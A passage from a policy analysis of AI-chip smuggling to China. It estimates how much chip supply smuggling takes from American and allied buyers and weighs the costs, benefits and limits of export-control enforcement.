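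If the smuggled chip is an H200, the loss may be much smaller. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, so it did not need to make another at the expense of a B200, and possibly no other buyer wanted the smuggled one. The loss therefore depends heavily on which chips are smuggled. Blackwells made up about half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, but they would amount to about 350,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of that year's total. So most of the computing power smuggled that year was in chips that other customers were waiting for.

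### A formula for displacement

IFP's test gives a yes or no, which is what a licensing officer needs. Estimating the size of the loss requires knowing roughly how manufacturers and other buyers respond to a new customer. In an ordinary market, the extra demand raises the price, so manufacturers produce a little more and other buyers purchase a little less. The new customer's chips come partly from the added production and partly from the chips other buyers no longer purchase.

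Let *s* be the supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. Let *d* be the demand elasticity, written as a positive number: the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. For a small increase in demand, the share that comes from other buyers is

**displaced share = *d* ÷ (*s* + *d*)**

Suppose that smuggling adds demand equal to 3 per cent of the market, that the elasticity of supply, *s*, is 0.1 and that the elasticity of other buyers' demand, *d*, is 0.5. These elasticities are illustrative, not measured. Each 1 per cent rise in price increases output by 0.1 per cent and reduces other buyers' purchases by 0.5 per cent, so smugglers can buy an additional 0.6 per cent of the market. The price has to rise by 5 per cent for them to buy the full 3 per cent. Output is then 0.5 per cent higher and other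 buyers get 2.5 per cent less, which means that 83 per cent of the smuggled chips would otherwise have gone to them. If *s* is zero, output does not rise and other buyers lose one chip for each chip smuggled, whatever the value of *d*.

IFP's calculation assumes that *s* is zero. This is a reasonable simplification for 2026, but some of IFP's own evidence suggests that the true value was slightly higher. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of certain gaming cards by 30 to 40 per cent to use the memory in AI chips. IFP also considers a case in which Nvidia gets TSMC capacity that would otherwise have gone to Apple, so the shortage falls on buyers of iPhones and Macs. A fixed number of factories can therefore make more AI chips for a while by making fewer of something else. There is a limit to this, because AI chips already use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, and SemiAnalysis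 expects them to use 86 per cent in 2027.

Other buyers also pay more for the chips they do get. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* argued that while supply is constrained, extra Chinese demand "competes directly with existing customers". It said this might let Nvidia raise its average prices enough to offset the 25 per cent surcharge on H200 sales to China. In the example above, the price rises by 5 per cent for everyone. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, so its customers would pay roughly $5 billion more a quarter. Most of this would be a transfer from American and allied buyers to Nvidia and its suppliers. An AI laboratory or a university would bear the cost, but the American economy as a whole would not lose in the way it does from a missing chip.

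### When chips are allotted by queue

The formula describes a market where the price rises until demand equals supply. Chip rental works roughly like that, but sales of new chips often don't, because TSMC and Nvidia hold prices below what some customers would pay and decide who gets the available output.

If the price does not change, it gives producers no new reason to make more chips and buyers no new reason to buy fewer. Each chip a front company receives is then one fewer for the customers behind it in the queue, until output rises for some other reason. The size of this loss does not depend on the elasticity of demand.

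It matters who bears the loss. A price rise mainly drives out the buyers who value the chips least, but when buyers have to queue, the one who goes without might be a hospital's research group or a cloud firm that would gladly have paid double. Smaller customers, which lack the large cloud companies' long contracts, probably bear more than their share of the loss.

Smuggling also delays legitimate buyers. JPMorgan estimates that manufacturers shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025, and 280,000 smuggled chips would be about ten days of that output. If all legitimate customers had waited in a single queue, a year of smuggling would have delayed those at the end by about ten days. That is a short wait for most buyers, although computing power is worth more to an AI company now than the same amount next year.

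Both the formula and the queue assume that, without smuggling, the Chinese customer would want no chips. But a company that cannot get smuggled B200s may rent them in Malaysia, and American and allied buyers would still be without those chips. Such rentals were generally lawful until November 2026. Stopping a smuggling route therefore frees fewer chips than the route was taking, unless limits on renting are also effective.

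### How much supply have other buyers lost?

The table below applies several displaced shares to Epoch AI's estimate of the total computing power smuggled through the end of 2025. It holds *d* at 0.5 and varies *s*. The columns use the bottom, median and top of Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval, and losses are in H100-equivalents.

| Supply elasticity (illustrative) | Displaced share | If 290,000 smuggled | If 660,000 smuggled | If 1.6 million smuggled |
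|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 83% | 240,000 | 550,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | 145,000 | 330,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 33% | 97,000 | 220,000 | 530,000 |

How much smugglers moved is more uncertain than what share of it would otherwise have gone to American and allied buyers. The estimated loss to those buyers is more than five times as large at the top of Epoch AI's interval as at the bottom, and three times as large at the highest displaced share as at the lowest.

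One-for-one displacement is hard to defend for the whole period Epoch AI's estimate covers, because the estimate stops at the end of 2025, before chips became the tightest limit on most AI companies. Other buyers were clearly waiting for the Blackwells smuggled in 2025, which account for about 350,000 of the 660,000 H100-equivalents. The case for one-for-one displacement is weaker for the H100s and H200s that made up most of the rest, especially late in 2025. If Epoch AI's median is right, a loss of 220,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents seems reasonable for 2024 and 2025. Using Epoch AI's whole interval widens the range to about 100,000 to 1.3 million.

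For 2026 the displaced share should be higher, at least until the autumn, but the amount of smuggling is less certain. If smugglers moved as much computing power as in 2025, a displaced share of 83 to 100 per cent would mean a loss of 400,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Using Epoch AI's interval for 2025 widens the range to about 160,000 to 1.3 million. If the loss followed the distribution of computing power, perhaps three-quarters of it would fall on users in the United States. Allied countries would bear much of the rest, but the formula also counts buyers in non-allied countries other than China.

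Some evidence suggests that smuggling continued on this scale. *No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), found at least $11 billion worth of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. Servers shipped from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. If all were B200s, they would amount to 550,000 H100-equivalents. However, the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and some of the chips may have been older.

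The firm's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that, cumulatively, restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, not counting models that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips. That is one kilowatt per chip, about what a B200 draws by itself.

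If the figure also includes the rest of the server and its cooling, at perhaps two kilowatts a chip, the total would be closer to 750,000. This is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips through 2025 plus another 280,000 in 2026, but the match depends on a guess about what SemiAnalysis was measuring. The firm sells the detailed data to subscribers and gives no uncertainty range for its public figure. If 1.5 million is closer to the truth, the losses were towards the top of the ranges above.

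### Does Chinese demand pay for new factories?

Over several years, smuggled chips are less likely to displace other purchases one for one, because extra demand encourages manufacturers to add capacity. Smuggled chips add to that demand as much as any others, since Nvidia receives the full price for a server that a front company buys and counts the order in its forecasts of future sales. Without those orders, Nvidia and its suppliers might have planned for a slightly smaller market.

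Nvidia is now paying for some of the expansion. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, described deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of packaging, testing and other components. The additional supply should arrive between 2027 and 2028. The deals show that supply responds to demand, but slowly. An order placed in 2025 took chips from other buyers in 2025 or 2026, and any capacity it helped to pay for will open a year or more later, when the shortage may already be easing.

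With a long-run supply elasticity of 1, the displaced share would fall to a third. It would be even lower if manufacturers could eventually expand at little extra cost. But smugglers' demand can disappear when prosecutors unseal an indictment, so it is a poor reason to build a factory that takes years to pay for itself. If suppliers suspect that many South-East Asian orders are bound for China, they may give those orders less weight when deciding how much capacity to build.

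In the legal trade with China, orders for H200s led Nvidia to ask TSMC for more production, according to SiliconANGLE. Two months after Nvidia began making the H200s, it reportedly reassigned the capacity to Vera Rubin, which suggests that the H200s had been using existing capacity.

### Is the smuggled share too small to matter?

In Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would be about 2 per cent of that quarter's revenue.

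These figures are a good reason not to blame smuggling for the shortage. Ending it would not have cleared the queue for Blackwell chips or brought rents back to their 2025 level. But smuggling's small share does not affect whether each smuggled chip displaces another. When output is fixed, each chip sold to one buyer is one fewer for the others, however few that buyer takes. The small share also weakens the argument about new factories, since smuggling too small to cause much of a shortage would not pay for much new capacity.

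Three per cent can still matter a lot to some buyers. The National AI Research Resource's whole budget could rent about 1,250 H100s for a year. One per cent of a loss of 550,000 H100-equivalents is 5,500, more than four times as many. Chips recovered from smugglers would not necessarily go to researchers, and large cloud companies would probably get most of them, but buyers with little money would still benefit from lower rents.

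### Would the chips have had power?

In 2024 and 2025, electricity was usually a tighter limit than chips, so an American company that had filled its data centres might have left an extra B200 unused. Losing that chip to a smuggler would have cost the company money but would not have reduced its computing power, at least until its next data centre opened.

This objection holds for some buyers but not all. A cloud firm with spare electricity could have used chips that another firm had nowhere to install. The backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025 also shows that many customers expected to be able to use them. A chip that arrives six months before its data centre is ready loses some of its value but can still run for years. On balance, the power shortage is a reason to use the lower displaced shares for 2024 and 2025, but a much weaker reason to do so for the first half of 2026.

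Chips can also sit idle in China. Most of the H200s licensed for China had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Those were legal imports, and smuggled chips can go wherever there is power. But if a chip moves from an American data centre that could have run it to a Chinese one that cannot, American users lose computing power without anyone else gaining it.

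### The halt in South-East Asia

Nvidia's halt to server shipments in South-East Asia in November 2026 is a rough test of whether smuggling takes chips from other buyers. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let them ship servers already on order, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Nanos and colleagues add that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell chips they already had. If supply is close to zero-sum, other customers should soon be using most of this hardware.

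B200 rents dipped after their November peak, as one would expect if more chips were becoming available. But B300 rents had been falling since mid-October, a month before the new US rule took effect, so the halt can't explain that fall.

Dell and Supermicro may also struggle to find other buyers for the servers they are holding back. Brokers were already reporting unsold machines elsewhere, and if nobody else wants a server, the order from Malaysia was not depriving another buyer of it. The clearest evidence would be the delivery times the two companies quote American, European and Japanese customers for the same models. If those times shorten because of the halt, the South-East Asian orders had been delaying deliveries to other buyers. If the machines stay in warehouses into 2027, displacement in late 2026 was well below one for one.

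## Why does a shortage raise the stakes of enforcement?

During a shortage, each smuggled chip does more harm because the buyers who lose it can't easily order another. For this reason, CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip shortages "add urgency to countering chip smuggling" and called on Washington to step up enforcement. The conclusion is probably right, but most of the benefit of enforcement comes from keeping chips out of China, and that benefit depends only partly on how hard it is for Americans to buy them.

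CNAS makes its case in a few sentences. With one addition about smugglers' profits, the full argument is:

1. Stopping a smuggled chip keeps it from a rival.
2. The chip, or the capacity to make it, can go to an American or allied buyer instead.
3. Both results are worth more when chips are scarce.
4. Scarcity also raises smugglers' profits, so the same amount of policing deters fewer of them.

If all of this holds, a government should spend more on enforcement during a shortage than during a glut.

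### China's shortage and everyone else's

China was short of advanced chips well before 2026, because export controls stopped it from buying them and its own factories could not make enough. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable AI models built entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was public, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. After the first Supermicro charges, Leland Miller, a member of a US commission on China, attributed smuggling schemes to "enormous desperation" in the Chinese tech industry, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. This shortage would continue even if TSMC had capacity to spare, so stopping a chip from reaching China would still matter a good deal.

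Smuggling does more harm to American and allied supply during a worldwide shortage, because buyers who lose chips to smugglers cannot easily replace them. The shortage also raises the price of renting chips abroad, which leaves Chinese buyers blocked by enforcement with fewer alternatives.

### What happens to 10,000 B200s

How much enforcement achieves depends on when it happens. If smugglers ordered 10,000 B200s, those chips would provide about as much computing power as 25,000 H100s. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took roughly 25,000 chips of the time, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, although a leading model could need millions by 2030.

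If the seller becomes suspicious and refuses the order, the servers can go straight to the next customer. For early 2026, it seems reasonable to assume that 83 to 100 per cent of the chips would go to other buyers, who would gain about 21,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents. They would gain less in December 2026, when some servers had no buyers.

The government can block shipments long before a prosecution. Epoch AI notes that BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment became public. But it can also act late. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet the Commerce Department added the firm to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, only on 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US technology controls, reports that the department had delayed the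 listing for months.

If customs officers instead seize the servers in transit, they keep them from China but also leave them unused for a while. Prosecutors may need the hardware as evidence, and cases are slow. Liaw, for example, was charged in March 2026 and was still awaiting trial in December. At early December's rental price of $8.92 an hour per B200, keeping 10,000 of them in storage for a year would mean losing about $780 million in rent. Authorities could limit the loss by keeping a few servers as evidence and selling the rest early, where the law allows it.

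An arrest after delivery recovers no chips, so it helps only by deterring other smugglers or breaking up a network that would have ordered more. To do as much good as refusing the sale would have, the arrest has to prevent another order of the same size, which is quite possible with a scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one.

| What happens to the order | H100-equivalents kept from China | H100-equivalents other buyers gain |
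|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0 | 0 |
| The seller refuses it | 25,000 | 21,000 to 25,000, at once |
| Customs officers seize it in transit | 25,000 | None at first, and up to 25,000 if the authorities later sell the chips |
| Police arrest the smugglers after delivery | 0 | 0, unless the arrest prevents later orders |

When investigators catch a repeat offender, much of what they learn is about earlier shipments, and it comes too late to recover the hardware. A successful prosecution therefore won't necessarily return any chips to American buyers, even if CNAS is right that every smuggled chip leaves fewer for Americans.

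### Smugglers' margins

A smuggler pays for the chips in advance and loses the money if customs officers seize them. Leaving aside fines and prison, the smuggler breaks even when

**share of shipments lost = 1 − (cost ÷ resale price)**

Suppose that shipping, bribes and front companies add 20 per cent to the purchase price. Epoch AI's range for resale prices is 1.5 to 2 times the purchase price. Smuggling stops being profitable once the authorities intercept 20 per cent of shipments at the bottom of that range, or 40 per cent at the top. A one-third rise in the resale price therefore doubles the share of shipments they have to intercept.

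The threat of punishment raises a smuggler's expected costs, but perhaps not by much. Grunewald and Fist say that several of the cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. One broker on Epoch AI's list bought chips for about $50 million and sold them for $103 million. The risk of a $200 million penalty would cancel out that profit only if he thought his chance of paying it was more than one in four. According to Grunewald and Fist, smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to penalties, and a broker who stays in China may never pay one. They estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in three reported cases, while the bureau's enforcement budget is $55 million a year.

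It is less clear that a *worldwide* shortage widens these margins. A front company that obtains B200s at Nvidia's normal price can rent them out legally instead of smuggling them. At early December 2026 rates, the rent would have covered their cost in about nine months. A worldwide shortage makes legal business more profitable too, so smuggling becomes more attractive only if prices rise faster in China than elsewhere. No public series of Chinese resale prices covers 2026.

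Scarcity inside China clearly encourages smuggling. The best evidence is that smuggling rose after the United States worsened China's shortage by blocking the H20 in April 2025. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the C4ADS study of smuggling routes, describes China's ability to obtain restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive" after years of controls. One would expect this if the profits outweigh the risks, but it can't show how much smuggling the controls have prevented. The effect of scarcity outside China is a plausible guess.

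### Is denial or recovered supply worth more?

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including the 660,000 smuggled ones, while the rest of the world had about 18 million, or 9 times as many.

If sellers had refused every smuggler's order, other buyers would have gained perhaps 400,000 H100-equivalents, near the middle of the range that seems reasonable for 2024 and 2025. China would have had 1.34 million instead of 2 million. The ratio of other buyers' computing power to China's would have risen from 9 to almost 14. Nearly all of that increase comes from China having less, since the ratio would have reached only 9.2 if other buyers had gained the 400,000 and China had kept its 2 million.

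This result holds across most of the uncertainty about the amount of smuggling. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, smuggled chips made up about 18 per cent of China's computing power and about 1.5 per cent of the world's. The result depends more on whether one counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they control another million H100-equivalents that way, as ChinaTalk estimates, the ratio would have risen from under 6 to a little over 7.

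Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement could double the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12. Its scenario combines action against smuggling with limits on remote access and an end to H200 licences, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of stopping smuggling. In a second scenario, the United States steers Chinese customers toward renting from American cloud companies. Rhodium Group thinks both scenarios require closing the smuggling routes, because customers who can easily get smuggled chips have less reason to accept American conditions.

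The case for enforcement therefore rests mostly on keeping chips from China. Someone who thinks the United States gains from Chinese dependence on Nvidia will give that aim less weight, and may even think it harmful. For that person the case has to rest on supply, which can justify a modest increase in enforcement. If smuggling deprived other buyers of 400,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, at about $18,000 each, the total price of those chips was $7 billion to $9 billion. The buyers would have paid that price, so they lost only the difference between it and what the chips were worth to them. If that difference averaged 5 per cent of the price, the loss was around $400 million. Doubling the $55 million enforcement budget would then pay for itself if it freed about a seventh of those chips for other buyers.

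Enforcement leaves more chips for US and allied buyers, but this benefit will shrink as new factories open and may already be shrinking. Keeping chips from China will remain useful for as long as China cannot make or buy enough good ones. CNAS is right that the shortage adds urgency, but most of the reason for enforcement will remain even if the shortage ends in 2027 or 2028.

### Renting instead of smuggling

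Blocking a smuggler's order achieves less if the Chinese customer rents chips abroad instead. If the customer in the example replaces half of the 10,000 B200s with rented chips, refusing the sale keeps only 12,500 H100-equivalents from China and frees about 10,500 to 12,500 for others.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). That is roughly true for a company training a model, but a cloud firm can cut off a tenant, while nobody outside China can easily switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that Washington might have left cloud access open to see what Chinese companies were doing, protect American firms' market share and preserve leverage for later.

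By then Congress had begun to move against remote access. Representative Michael Lawler had introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the House passed the bill, but it had not become law by mid-November 2026, when senators were working on several other chip proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted that in January Congress was showing more interest in restricting remote access just as the administration was reopening H200 sales, which it said sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted.

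A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). By August, the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, had drawn attention to the issue, and a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

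The administration's November rule did part of what Lawler's bill would do, though a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law. The threshold of 12 million TPP is about 330 B200s, so a Chinese company that wanted 10,000 of them without a licence would have to spread them over about 30 unlinked data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that facilities count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Separate sites would work well for answering users' questions but would be poorly suited to training one large model. The rule also applies to data centres that start renting to Chinese companies after importing their chips.

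Data centres in the United States are a bigger gap, because the rule leaves them out. Rogelberg cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that these data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access. ByteDance accounts for most of this. The group expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The central estimate is equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, six times the order in the example. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns a fifth, rather than Chinese AI laboratories.

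BIS has few tools to stop these rentals. The Carnegie Endowment explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act would presumably give the bureau more power over such rentals. Without it, Chinese customers could move from Malaysia to Texas, where they would compete with American tenants for data centres. So far they seem to prefer other countries, probably because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

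### Chinese chips and more efficient methods

If a blocked buyer turns to Huawei chips made in China, the B200s remain available to other buyers, because those Huawei chips don't use TSMC's capacity. The switch also reduces China's loss of computing power, but probably not by much in the short run. Chinese factories can make only a limited number of AI chips, so when one company obtains more Huawei processors, there are generally fewer for another.

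Over several years, the extra demand could help Huawei expand. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen the system of incentives behind China's AI development by deepening the dependence that drives it. In response to a similar argument, CNAS says Beijing is already spending billions on domestic chips. Beijing has turned away legal H20s and H200s, so it is unlikely to need a crackdown on smuggling as a reason to support its own industry.

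China's own chip production could still determine how long denying it foreign chips works. In Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the United States has 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows quickly. Access to high-bandwidth memory may affect how fast it grows. CNAS proposes allowing exports of this memory only to approved chip designers, which would be practical because few companies need to buy it separately. This would also protect US supply, since Nvidia and Google can't use memory that goes into Chinese processors.

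Chinese companies can also do more with the chips they have. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) showed that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large, a strong model for its time, on H20s that it could buy legally. Tencent divided the model into specialised parts, only some of which worked on any given input. To save memory, it also stored numbers less precisely and spread the model across many chips. The paper concluded that limits based on hardware performance were failing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that released a competitive model much more cheaply than its American rivals.

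These examples show that a company can build a good model with fewer or weaker chips, but it might still build a better one with more. The H20 was an American chip with plenty of memory, and Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. American companies can use efficient methods too. CNAS finds that efficiency gains have not reduced their total demand for computing power, because the use of AI has grown faster. The same is probably true in China, where buyers have paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled chips. A method that doubles what each chip can do also doubles what China gets from 10,000 smuggled B200s.

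### Delays for honest buyers

Stricter checks delay legitimate customers, and those delays do more harm during a shortage. Under the November rule, exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. The rule also adds a licence requirement for South-East Asia and Brazil but exempts American-owned companies, so a Japanese company's data centre in Singapore may have to wait for approval while an American competitor there does not.

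Chatham House argues that Washington's frequent policy changes have already made it hard for allies to plan. This licence requirement, which arrived largely without warning, adds to the problem. The rule exempts some shipments already on their way, but only for 30 days.

Such checks increase the supply available to honest buyers only if officials target them well enough. Suppose the checks leave 100,000 B200s meant for honest buyers idle for a month, but free 10,000 that smugglers would have taken. The buyers lose 100,000 chip-months of use, which the freed chips make up in ten months. If the same checks free only 1,000 chips, making up the loss takes more than eight years, by which time the chips will probably be obsolete. Denying chips to China might still justify the checks, but allied buyers would have less computing power as a result.

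Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft's study, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks will probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. If officials extended the same broad licence requirements to those places, they would delay many more honest buyers for each smuggler they stopped.

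## How well are the smuggling routes policed, and would tracking chips help?

American authorities have uncovered some very large alleged smuggling schemes, but usually after the chips were gone. They began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but prosecutors did not link criminal charges to its purchases until December 2026. Tracking could shorten such delays, because a chip that left its declared data centre would either respond from the wrong place or stop responding. Tracking would not show who was renting the chip, and investigators would still have to follow up each warning.

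### Who enforces the rules

BIS writes the export controls, decides on licences and employs its own investigators. It can hold a shipment, add a company to the Entity List and fine a foreign firm without waiting for a court. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and if the accused is abroad, it usually needs another government to extradite them. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS and US customs can see these filings. Officials have little reason to question a filing that names a plausible customer in Taiwan or Malaysia, because the alleged crime happens after delivery.

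Companies do much of the checking before a sale. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what a reseller does with a chip only if they know the reseller intends to divert it. They must ask questions when an order looks suspicious, and they can't protect themselves by avoiding the answers. But this duty gives them little reason to track a chip after selling it. Checks can also fail inside a company. In the Supermicro case, a co-founder allegedly knew exactly where the servers were going, but the company's compliance staff did not.

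Checks before a sale can still work, as they did when a supplier stopped the Zheng group's $170 million order. Companies sometimes act faster than the government. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed 17 months before the Commerce Department put the firm on the Entity List.

The United States depends on other governments to enforce its export controls abroad. It claims jurisdiction over the goods wherever they go, but a BIS agent can't search a warehouse in Johor or demand a Singaporean company's records without local help. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace chips through foreign companies unless the governments involved have formally agreed to cooperate.

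Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan have all opened cases of their own. In the Taiwanese B300 case, the authorities stopped 56 of 130 servers, or about 43 per cent, and the other 74 allegedly reached China. On the earlier assumptions about costs, smuggling becomes unprofitable when 40 per cent of servers are stopped, even if buyers in China pay double the normal price. This scheme may therefore have lost money even before any court penalties. Few others can have had such a large share stopped, because most of the servers in the known cases had already reached China when investigators learned of them.

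### Budgets and staff

BIS is small for the job of policing the smuggling routes. Congress gave it $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer. That is less than a tenth of what Company-1 allegedly spent on Supermicro servers in two years. Her firm, Torres Trade Law, puts the enforcement part of the budget at $122 million.

The $122 million is plausible given official figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists $54.7 million for export enforcement in 2024 and a request for $158.1 million in 2026. Congress seems to have more than doubled the 2024 amount but given the bureau less than it requested. The comparison is approximate because the official figures cover only the defence-related part of the budget.

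| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Export enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $190 million | $55 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | $301 million, or $255 million by another account | Requested |

Both figures for 2027 come from Torres Trade Law, and the higher one, $301 million, fits the staffing plan better. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports a request for 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reports another 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases. These total 370 positions, the number of new posts Torres Trade Law gives alongside the $301 million. The lower figure may leave out some of the same work.

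The 2027 request would pay for a total of 1,077 positions, up from 585 at BIS in 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. GAO found that the bureau's funding had roughly doubled since 2013, growing by $97 million, but that the recent increases went mainly to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology. It also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs. A bigger budget therefore does not guarantee more people working on chips.

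Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration and that enforcement was now stronger (*FY27 BIS Budget*). According to Torres Trade Law, he also argued that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money at the time, but the delays in the largest cases support his claim about the workload.

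Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said new agents would pay for themselves through fines. That would take about $152 million a year in extra penalties. One successful case against a large company could bring in that much, but cases against brokers in China would add little because the government can't easily collect from them.

Freeing chips for other buyers is unlikely to repay the whole increase in enforcement spending. If smuggling cost those buyers roughly $400 million in 2026, enforcement would have to free about 45 per cent of the smuggled chips to recover the additional $179 million. Doubling the 2024 budget of $55 million would have required freeing only about a seventh. BIS agents also enforce controls on much more than AI chips, so judging the increase by those chips alone is harsh. Even so, the case for the 2027 request depends mostly on the value of keeping chips and other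 technology from rivals.

### How long the cases take

Investigators rarely reveal when they first suspected someone, so the table below starts from the earliest relevant event in public accounts. The date for the Zheng group's charges comes from the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

| Case | Earliest event | Charges | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | October 2023: they order 750 servers | March 2026 | 29 months |
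| Supermicro and Company-1 | Late April 2025: $510 million of servers begin leaving for China | March 2026 | 11 months |
| Megaspeed | 2024: US authorities start investigating | December 2026, against Shao but not the company | At least 23 months |

The Supermicro case looks quickest, but its late starting date understates how long the authorities took. Company-1 had been buying since 2024, and prosecutors say the shipments in April and May were only part of the scheme. Half a billion dollars' worth of servers allegedly left within about three weeks, so even a three-month investigation can miss most of a scheme.

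Long investigations may identify the people paying for the servers, whereas an early arrest might catch only a warehouse manager. BIS can quietly stop shipments in the meantime, as it did with Company-1. Delay does the most harm when nobody outside the scheme knows the servers are missing, a problem that tracking could solve.

### Do prosecutions deter smugglers?

The public evidence that prosecutions deter smugglers is weak. SemiAnalysis found $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, but its public total does not separate the months before and after the Supermicro charges. Court files do not show how many people the law deterred, because those who give up on smuggling leave no record.

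The alleged conduct in these cases suggests that smugglers tend to adapt. Zheng allegedly had a partner remove China from a sales pitch, and Liaw allegedly looked for another company to put on the order after Supermicro blocked Megaspeed. Both men seem to have responded to the risk of detection by hiding their activity rather than stopping it. However, they did so before the 2026 charges, when the United States had brought few large prosecutions.

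Prosecutions should have more effect on people American courts can reach. Two of the four people charged in the Supermicro case are fugitives, and at least one of them is probably in China. A financier in Shenzhen may carry on despite the indictment, but an executive at an American company has a career and assets to lose. Large schemes often need such an insider to approve the allocation of scarce servers. The charges against Liaw could therefore make insiders harder to recruit, even if they don't deter the customers.

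Better information would also let investigators act sooner. A Senate bill from May 2026 would pay rewards to people who report export violations (congress.wiki, 2026). It generally excludes company officers who handle internal reports of wrongdoing, and also compliance and audit staff, who are among the people most likely to notice a false customer. Sales and warehouse workers could apparently still claim rewards. The Senate seems to have passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May, and the House received it the next day, according to Congress Docket.

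### What site audits can find

In a site audit, an inspector visits a data centre and checks the serial numbers of its chips against a list of those that should be there. Avellar and Grunewald rate this one of the most effective methods, but they would keep it for high-risk exports because it takes so much labour. They propose that independent auditors accredited by BIS do some of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

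Inspectors also need a reliable list of the chips at each site. BIS can see how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer over time, but exporters do not have to keep a record of what is at each site today. The bureau does require foreign data centres with advance approval to receive chips to keep such records and report twice a year. For other sites, an inspector may know only that a building looks too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds, though even this can be a useful clue.

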